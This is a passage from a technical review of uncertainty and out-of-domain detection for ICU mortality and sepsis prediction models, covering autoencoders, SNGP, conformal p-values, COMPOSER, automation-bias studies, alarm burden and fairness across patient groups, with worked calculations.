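| OLVG | Academic hospital and OLVG | 0.646 | 0.853 |
| Academic hospital | Maasstad and OLVG | 0.771 | 0.867 |

Lower agreement between the autoencoders went with worse predictions. On OLVG's patients, OLVG's own model had an AUROC of 0.740, compared with 0.710 for the academic hospital's model and 0.689 for Maasstad's. This suggests a pattern, but three hospitals are too few to establish one. Agreement is also an imperfect measure of similarity, because two autoencoders can rank patients in the same order even if one gives all of them much higher novelty scores.

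The scores were less useful for individual patients. Dam and colleagues divided the academic hospital's patients by their score from the pooled autoencoder, which was not trained on that hospital's data. As the score rose, the performance of the academic hospital's own model fell, while that of the outside models was lower but fairly stable. If high scores had identified patients whose data differed from the outside models' training data, the performance of those models should have fallen most. Without the cardiac surgery patients, all the models performed similarly.

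Every model did worse on patients above the 99th percentile of the score, which supports a warning for extreme cases. But 1% of the academic hospital's test patients is about 30 people in each of the five test sets, of whom about two would be readmitted or die, so the size of the drop in performance is very uncertain.

Some of the largest errors were in the predicted probabilities. OLVG's model predicted an average risk of 8.5% for the academic hospital's cardiac surgery patients, but only 2.2% were readmitted or died. Dam and colleagues suggest that the link between a patient's condition and the outcome differs between hospitals, for example because of local surgical techniques and discharge rules. An autoencoder can't detect this difference because it never uses the outcome.

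The prediction model is a product of Pacmed, the company behind the 2019 and 2020 studies. The academic hospital is entitled to royalties from Pacmed, where Dam worked part-time. Giovanni Cinà co-authored this study, the 2021 guidelines and the 2023 benchmark, so a small group of researchers produced most of the evidence on these detectors.

### Distance-aware networks

A mortality network can give two patients the same hidden values if the difference between them doesn't help to predict death in the training data, and no later step can recover that difference. A spectral-normalized neural Gaussian process (SNGP) is designed to prevent this, so that a single network can both predict risk and measure how far a patient is from the training patients.

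Its hidden layers should keep distances within fixed limits. For any two patients *x* and *x*′ with hidden values *h*(*x*) and *h*(*x*′), there should be positive constants *a* and *b* such that

*a*‖*x* − *x*′‖ ≤ ‖*h*(*x*) − *h*(*x*′)‖ ≤ *b*‖*x* − *x*′‖

A function is bi-Lipschitz if it can stretch or shrink distances only within fixed limits. Spectral normalization limits how much a layer can stretch distances by capping the largest singular value of its weight matrix. If a layer adds its result to its input, and the added part can stretch distances by at most a factor *c* below 1, the layer multiplies distances by between 1 − *c* and 1 + *c*. With *c* = 0.5, three such layers can shrink a distance to no less than an eighth of its original size.

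The last layer is a Gaussian process, a model whose uncertainty depends on how close a new case is to known ones. It measures the similarity of two patients as

*k* = exp(−‖*h*(*x*) − *h*(*x*′)‖² / 2*ℓ*²)

where *ℓ* sets the distance over which similarity fades. With a single training patient at distance *D* and no noise, the variance for a new patient is 1 − exp(−*D*²/*ℓ*²). It is 0 at the training patient, 0.22 at half of *ℓ*, 0.63 at *ℓ* and 0.98 at twice *ℓ*. An exact calculation is expensive with thousands of patients, so SNGP approximates the similarity function with random waves and the distribution of the weights with a normal distribution.

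Lindenmeyer and colleagues (2025) first compared SNGP with ensembles on artificial data with two features. They created unfamiliar points at least a set distance from the data and chose a threshold that flagged 10% of ordinary test points. SNGP detected every unfamiliar point, but the ensemble missed many, including almost all of those in the gaps between vertical stripes of data, even though its 27 networks had different sizes.

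The advantage was smaller on the altered MIMIC-III records. SNGP, a distance-aware network, missed 22.3% of the records with swapped measurements, while the ensemble missed 33.7%. Under the same normal approximation as before, the detection AUROC would be about 0.82 for SNGP and 0.75 for the ensemble.

The advantage may have been smaller partly because the guarantee about distances did not hold for these models. They were transformers, and standard attention layers are not bi-Lipschitz. Lindenmeyer and colleagues applied the limits only to the other layers. The transformers also averaged the hidden values of all measurements before the last step, which can erase differences between patients. If hidden values were proportional to heart rate, a patient with readings of 60 and 120 would have the same average as one with two readings of 90.

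Lindenmeyer and colleagues mention newer kinds of attention that limit stretching but did not test them. They also acknowledge that it is unknown how relevant altered records are to real, unfamiliar patient groups.

Results for a method that builds on the same idea as SNGP are a reason for caution. Zadorozhny and colleagues tested a network ending in a Gaussian process, and it was the only one of their six detectors whose score did not rise steadily for patients further from discharge. In the 2023 benchmark, it scored 0.734 when trained on eICU and tested on MIMIC-IV, well below the autoencoder's 0.965, and 0.598 on patients from other units.

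### Irrelevant variation, rare outcomes and missing values

Adding features can make an unusual patient harder to find. Suppose that unfamiliar patients differ from familiar ones by three standard deviations in one feature, that all features are independent, and that the detector scores each patient by squared distance from the average. The detection AUROC is about 0.85 with ten features but only about 0.57 with 588, because random variation in the other 587 features outweighs the difference. Real features are correlated, so the effect is weaker, but a developer still has to choose features without knowing which ones the next unfamiliar disease will affect.

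Some of that variation is unrelated to health. Dam and colleagues found that their hospitals recorded data at different frequencies, probably because of local habits, so they removed the counts of measurements. Two hospitals measured a heart enzyme in different ways, so the team kept only whether the test had been done. They also took logarithms of laboratory values, because autoencoders are sensitive to skewed data.

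Zadorozhny and colleagues warn that a density model may flag patients who belong to the population the mortality model is meant for, simply because the training data contains few patients like them. These are often the patients who will die, since death is the rarer outcome. Training separate density models for patients who die and patients who survive wouldn't solve this, because the hospital would need to know a patient's outcome to choose between them.

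A density model can also assign higher density to unfamiliar patients than to familiar ones. If a feature has the same average in both groups but a standard deviation of 2 among familiar patients and 1 among unfamiliar ones, the unfamiliar patients lie closer to the centre, where the density is highest. The detection AUROC is then 0.30, and with ten independent features like this it falls to about 0.02. A similar effect may explain why the flow scored only 0.318 on patients from outside the cardiovascular unit, although the autoencoder flagged many of them.

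Missing values are the least tested problem. Azizmalayeri and colleagues removed every patient who lacked a value for any feature they used, so the detectors received complete records. A hospital can't exclude its current patients this way. It has to fill in the missing values, and the detector then scores the filled-in values along with the measured ones.

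## From a score to a warning at the bedside

A hospital can turn an uncertainty score into a warning by picking a threshold and alerting the doctor whenever a patient scores above it. A low threshold catches more out-of-domain patients but also flags more in-domain patients. The detection AUROC averages over all thresholds, so it doesn't show how many warnings a given threshold will produce or how many of them will be correct.

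### What a threshold delivers

Suppose the scores of familiar and out-of-domain patients both follow normal distributions with the same spread, and the two averages lie *d* standard deviations apart. Then

AUROC = Φ(*d*/√2)

share of out-of-domain patients caught = 1 − Φ(*t* − *d*)

Φ(*z*) is the share of a standard normal distribution below *z*, and *t* is the threshold, in standard deviations above the familiar patients' average. If the hospital accepts false alarms for 5% of familiar patients, *t* is 1.645. An AUROC of 0.80, about what the best network reached on newborns, gives *d* = 1.19. The warning then flags 1 − Φ(0.455), or about 32%, of out-of-domain patients.

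How often a warning is right also depends on how common out-of-domain patients are. If 20 of 1,000 patients are out-of-domain, the warning appears for 6 or 7 of those 20 and for 49 of the 980 familiar patients. That makes about 55 warnings, of which roughly one in eight or nine is right. The table shows other combinations for the same 20 in 1,000.

| Detection AUROC | False alarms among familiar patients | Out-of-domain patients caught | Warnings per 1,000 patients | Warnings that are right |
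|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 5% | 10% | 51 | 4% |
| 0.80 | 1% | 13% | 12 | 21% |
| 0.80 | 5% | 32% | 55 | 12% |
| 0.80 | 10% | 46% | 107 | 9% |
| 0.95 | 5% | 75% | 64 | 23% |
| 1.00 | 5% | 100% | 69 | 29% |

Even a detector that caught every out-of-domain patient would be wrong in seven of ten warnings at this threshold, because the 49 false alarms would remain. A higher share of out-of-domain patients makes more difference. If a new disease accounted for 200 of the 1,000 patients, the detector with an AUROC of 0.80 would be right in 62% of its warnings. A correct warning means only that the patient comes from another population, and the predicted risk may still be accurate.

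### Conformal p-values

Real scores rarely follow a normal distribution, but a hospital can set the false-alarm rate without assuming any particular shape. The conformal method works with any score:

1. Set aside *n* familiar patients whose data played no part in training, and compute their scores.
2. Compute the new patient's score.
3. Calculate *p* = (1 + number of held-out patients who score at least as high)/(*n* + 1).
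4. Show a warning if *p* is 0.05 or less.

With 99 held-out patients, the warning appears if at most four of them score at least as high as the new patient, since (1 + 4)/100 = 0.05. The guarantee requires the new patient to be exchangeable with the held-out ones, meaning that shuffling the 100 patients would not change the probability of any set of scores. The new patient is then equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100, so the chance of ranking in the top five is 5%. Ties can only lower this chance. With fewer than 19 held-out patients, *p* can't get as low as 0.05, so no warning can appear.

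The 5% false-alarm rate is an average over all the groups of patients a hospital might have held out. The long-run rate a hospital gets from its own group will differ somewhat, with a standard deviation of about 2.2 percentage points for 99 held-out patients and 0.7 points for 999.

The guarantee applies only to familiar patients, so it doesn't ensure that the warning will flag unfamiliar ones. A randomly generated score would satisfy it and flag only 5% of unfamiliar patients. The plain network that Azizmalayeri and colleagues trained on MIMIC-IV would also satisfy it, even though the network was usually more confident about eICU patients than about familiar ones. Assuming normally distributed scores, the warning would appear for fewer than one in 1,000 eICU patients.

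Exchangeability can also fail for ordinary reasons, such as a new type of monitor or a hard winter. Kompa, Snoek and Beam (2021), in *Second opinion needed*, caution that conformal methods are not generally robust when the data shift after calibration. This is partly useful in a detector, since a shift should raise the number of warnings. Repeated checks are a more practical problem. The 5% false-alarm rate applies to each check, so a system that checks the same patient every hour for two days has 48 chances to raise a false alarm.

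### COMPOSER

COMPOSER, a sepsis prediction model, includes a check of this kind. Sepsis is a reaction to infection that damages the patient's own organs, and early antibiotics improve the chance of survival. Shashikumar, Wardi and colleagues developed and tested the model on 515,720 patients in the ICUs and emergency departments of two US academic health systems (*Artificial intelligence sepsis prediction algorithm learns to say "I don't know"*, 2021). Every hour, COMPOSER checks the patient's data and, if they pass, predicts whether the patient will develop sepsis within the next 4 to 48 hours.

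A network first condenses the patient's measurements into a shorter list of numbers. The check compares this list with two reference sets from the training data, one from hours that preceded sepsis and one from other hours. It measures similarity by the angle between two lists, so a list with every number ten times too large would get the same score as the original. If *p* is 0.05 or less for both sets, COMPOSER labels the hour "indeterminate" and doesn't report a risk of sepsis.

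The 5% guarantee does not apply to COMPOSER, because its reference sets are not random samples of familiar patients. Shashikumar and colleagues selected them by how many values were missing and how wrong the prediction was, and chose the limits that gave the best sepsis alarms. Depending on the patient group, COMPOSER rejected between 14% and 25% of all hours, even for new patients at the hospital where it was trained. An "indeterminate" label can therefore mean that the patient is unfamiliar, that many measurements are missing, or that the patient resembles cases the model tends to get wrong.

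The check seems to cause few missed sepsis cases. In the ICU groups, it rejected about a quarter of the hours without sepsis but only 12–14% of those with it, and it typically rejected every septic hour for only about 1% of septic patients.

At the second health system's ICUs, COMPOSER raised 0.043 false alarms per patient-hour, while an ordinary network with the same inputs raised 0.296. In a 20-bed unit, that is about one false alarm an hour instead of six. Shashikumar and colleagues credit the indeterminate label with this reduction. But the ordinary network also lacked COMPOSER's method of giving less weight to older measurements, so the comparison doesn't show how much the label contributed.

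The evaluation of COMPOSER in use has the same difficulty. *Impact of a deep learning sepsis prediction model on quality of care* (Boussina, Shashikumar and colleagues, 2024) compared 5,065 septic patients treated before two emergency departments introduced the system with 1,152 treated afterwards. Of the later patients, 9.5% died in hospital, while a statistical model of earlier trends had predicted 11.4% (95% interval 9.8% to 13.0%). The difference corresponds to about 22 lives over five months. Staff also followed the recommended steps of sepsis treatment in 53% of cases, compared with an expected 48%.

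The study was not randomised and had no comparison group from the same period. Mortality fell significantly at only one of the two hospitals. Boussina and colleagues acknowledge that the alerts may also have made staff more aware of sepsis in general. The result is promising for the system as a whole, but it provides almost no evidence about warnings for unfamiliar patients. Nurses received an alert when a patient's risk of sepsis was high, but a patient who failed the check got no risk score and so triggered no alert. A hospital would have to run COMPOSER with and without the check to measure what the check adds.

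### Ambiguous outcomes

"Uncertain" means something different in other conformal models. In *Development and Validation of an Interpretable Conformal Predictor to Predict Sepsis Mortality*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained a mortality model on patients with sepsis in MIMIC-IV and tested it on 4,187 others from the same hospital and 10,362 from eICU. Its AUROC was 0.858 for the patients from the same hospital and 0.800 for those from eICU.

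For each outcome, the model calculates a p-value by comparing the patient with held-out patients who had that outcome. At a confidence level of 90%, it keeps every outcome with a p-value above 0.10. The result can be survival, death, both or neither. "Both" means the model can't distinguish between the two outcomes at this confidence level, and Yang and colleagues want a clinician to review these patients. "Neither" is supposed to identify patients unlike those in the training data.

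| Result at 90% confidence | MIMIC-IV | eICU |
|---|---|---|
| One outcome, correct | 60.2% | 49.6% |
| One outcome, wrong | 10.5% | 11.8% |
| Both outcomes | 29.4% | 38.6% |
| Neither outcome | 0% | 0% |

No patient in either database got "neither" at any of the four reported confidence levels, although 93 of the 103 features differed significantly between the databases. This is because both p-values depend only on the predicted risk of death. The method includes survival in its prediction up to some maximum risk, and death from some minimum risk upwards. If the minimum is below the maximum, patients between them get "both" and nobody can get "neither". A model that gives "both" to 29% of patients therefore can't give "neither" to anyone at that confidence level, however unusual their record. An unfamiliar patient with a predicted risk of 3% would probably get "survival".

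The patients flagged for review were mostly the more seriously ill. Among survivors in MIMIC-IV, flagged patients had a median severity score of 55, compared with 39 for those with a correct single prediction. Their median stay in intensive care was 89 hours, compared with 55 hours. Yang and colleagues take the longer stays as support for the flags, but longer stays would also be expected if the flags followed the predicted risk.

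The 90% guarantee is also weaker than it sounds, because a prediction of "both" always counts as correct. When the model predicted a single outcome, it was wrong for 15% of the MIMIC-IV patients and 19% of the eICU patients. Yang and colleagues suggest treating a prediction of death alone as a red flag, but only 52% of the MIMIC-IV patients and 46% of the eICU patients with this prediction died.

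*Development and prospective implementation of a large language model based system* (Shashikumar, Mohammadi and colleagues, 2025) describes a newer version of COMPOSER that also checks uncertain predictions before raising an alarm. A prediction counts as uncertain when the sepsis score lies between 0.5 and 0.75, near the alarm threshold. For these predictions, a language model extracts symptoms from the patient's notes, and the system ranks possible diagnoses. It raises an alarm only if severe sepsis is among the top five and the notes suggest a bacterial infection. On stored records, this increased the share of correct alarms from 23% to 53% and barely changed the share of sepsis cases detected.

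*Integrating a Large Language Model Into Sepsis Predictive Tool Improves Clinical Acceptance* (2026), a conference abstract, reports that after two emergency departments switched to this version, the share of alerts that staff dismissed with the answer "no infection suspected" fell from 25–30% to 18–22%. The time to antibiotics did not change significantly. The result supports collecting more information about ambiguous patients. Collecting more information this way doesn't help an unfamiliar patient with a confidently low score, because the language model never reads that patient's notes.

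### Hiding the prediction

A hospital could hide predictions that may be worthless. Developers often assume that doctors will then decide as they would have without the model. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025), in *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, tested this assumption with 259 clinicians, who diagnosed and chose treatments for patients with acute respiratory failure in written cases based on real records. Each patient could have one or more of pneumonia, heart failure and chronic lung disease, and a model gave a separate prediction for each condition.

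For conditions that the model predicted incorrectly, clinicians chose the right treatment 62% of the time without the model and 50% of the time when they saw its predictions. When the system hid those predictions and told clinicians that the model was deferring to them, their accuracy partly recovered. But they left significantly more conditions untreated than without the model, especially if they had never used AI in their practice. They did this even though each of them had confirmed that a patient might or might not have the condition when the prediction was hidden.

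The experiment favored the system because Jabbour and colleagues used the known diagnoses to decide which predictions to hide. The system hid every wrong prediction, and only about 11% of the hidden predictions were correct. A real detector would hide many good predictions and miss many bad ones. In intensive care, staff might mistake a missing mortality risk for a sign that the patient is safe.

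An earlier experiment outside medicine gave a more favourable result. In *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction*, Bondi, Koster and colleagues (2021) asked people to find animals in photographs from automatic wildlife cameras. A model had deferred on all the test photographs because its scores fell in a middle range. People did best when they knew that the model had deferred but did not see its answer. The task, like mortality prediction, had a single yes-or-no outcome, but the study by Jabbour and colleagues tested real clinicians. Neither study tested warnings that are wrong seven times out of eight.

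### Showing the prediction with a caution

Kompa and colleagues see abstention mainly as a way to get a human's attention, and write that the doctor could still see the model's output. Showing the output avoids the ambiguity of a missing number, but a wrong number can still influence someone who knows it is doubtful. In *Explainable Uncertainty Estimation for Reliable Medical AI* (2026), five medical experts saw images of blood cells with a model's prediction and an uncertainty score. They agreed with the wrong predictions in 12 of 30 responses. The sample is tiny, and the experts might have agreed even more often without the score, but seeing the score was clearly not enough to prevent these errors.

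The wording of a warning may affect how well doctors use it. *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling* (2026) describes a skin cancer screening experiment in which people relied on a model more appropriately when they saw its uncertainty as a frequency. For the detector in the first example, an accurate warning in this format would state that about one in eight patients flagged is unlike those the model learned from. Many doctors would ignore such a warning, often correctly.

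### Checking the data

A third response is to ask staff to recheck the measurements. They might find a mistyped heart rate, a loose sensor or a missing blood test, and correcting it would help the patient even if the prediction was right. An input-based detector can often show which measurements make the patient unusual, so staff know where to look.

False alarms also do less harm with this response. If a check takes five minutes, the detector with an AUROC of 0.80 requires about 43 minutes of checking for each out-of-domain patient it finds. That seems reasonable, but hiding seven or eight usable predictions to suppress a doubtful one does not. The response and the threshold therefore have to be chosen together, with a stricter threshold for hiding a prediction than for rechecking the data.

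Shashikumar and colleagues acknowledged in 2021 that it was not obvious how staff should treat an indeterminate patient differently from a low-risk one. They suggested grouping indeterminate patients by whether their records had many missing values, in which case staff could order more tests, and by whether their risk scores were high or low. This would be more useful than a single label because a doctor can act on a missing blood test more easily than on a statement that the patient is unusual.

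No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have tested whether warnings about out-of-domain patients improve the decisions of intensive care staff who use a mortality model. The closest recent study in intensive care is *Intelligent Reasoning Cues* (Sivaraman, Mason and colleagues, 2026). The researchers interviewed six ICU teams and watched 25 physicians make treatment decisions about complex sepsis cases with several kinds of computer-generated information, including a list of the patient's unusual features. The physicians valued information that fitted the decision they were making and added to what they already knew. A warning that a patient has a rare disease would add nothing new for a doctor who had already made the diagnosis.

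### Alarm burden and false reassurance

The number of warnings depends heavily on how often the system checks. In an ICU that admits five patients a day, with one check per patient and a 5% false-alarm rate, staff would see a warning every three or four days, and about one a month would be correct. If a 20-bed unit checked every patient every hour with the same false-alarm rate, there would be about 24 false alarms a day. For comparison, Boussina and colleagues counted 1.65 COMPOSER alerts per nurse per month, and nurses closed only 5.9% of them without giving an answer.

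Cutting the number of warnings makes false reassurance worse. In the first example, 13 or 14 of the 20 out-of-domain patients get no warning. Among patients without a warning, 1.4% are out-of-domain, compared with 2% of all patients, so the absence of a warning is almost no evidence that a patient resembles those the model was trained on. A doctor who trusts the prediction more because no warning appeared could do worse than one who has no warning system.

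A detector that misses most unfamiliar patients can still be useful if the hospital counts its warnings. Suppose 40 of the next 200 patients have a new disease. The detector would flag about 13 of them and 8 of the other 160, or 21 in all. If all 200 were familiar, it would flag about 10, with a standard deviation of 3, so the excess would probably reveal that something had changed. Shashikumar and colleagues proposed using weekly or monthly rates of indeterminate cases in this way to trigger model updates.

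### Groups with more warnings

A false-alarm rate of 5% is an average over all familiar patients, and the rate can differ widely between groups. If 10% of patients belong to an ethnic minority, a rate of 4% for the majority and 14% for the minority still averages 5%. A group with few patients in the training data may well have unusual scores more often. In the 2019 experiment, average uncertainty rose for Black patients when the model had not trained on any. Yang and colleagues list their patients' ethnicity but don't report how often each group was flagged for review.

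Extra warnings can be justified if the model predicts less well for the group, because leaving them out would hide a problem from the doctor. If the predictions are just as good, the warnings only deprive these patients' doctors of useful information. If the system also hides predictions, and clinicians undertreat when a prediction is missing, as they did in the study by Jabbour and colleagues, the harm would fall mostly on the group with the most warnings.

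A hospital can equalise false alarm rates across groups by comparing each patient only with held-out patients from the same group, much as Yang and colleagues calculate a separate p-value for each outcome. This requires reliable records of ethnicity and enough held-out patients in every group. The warnings may still catch a larger share of bad predictions in one group than in another. To check whether extra warnings for a group are justified, the hospital has to compare the model's predictions with those patients' outcomes, separately for those with and without a warning.
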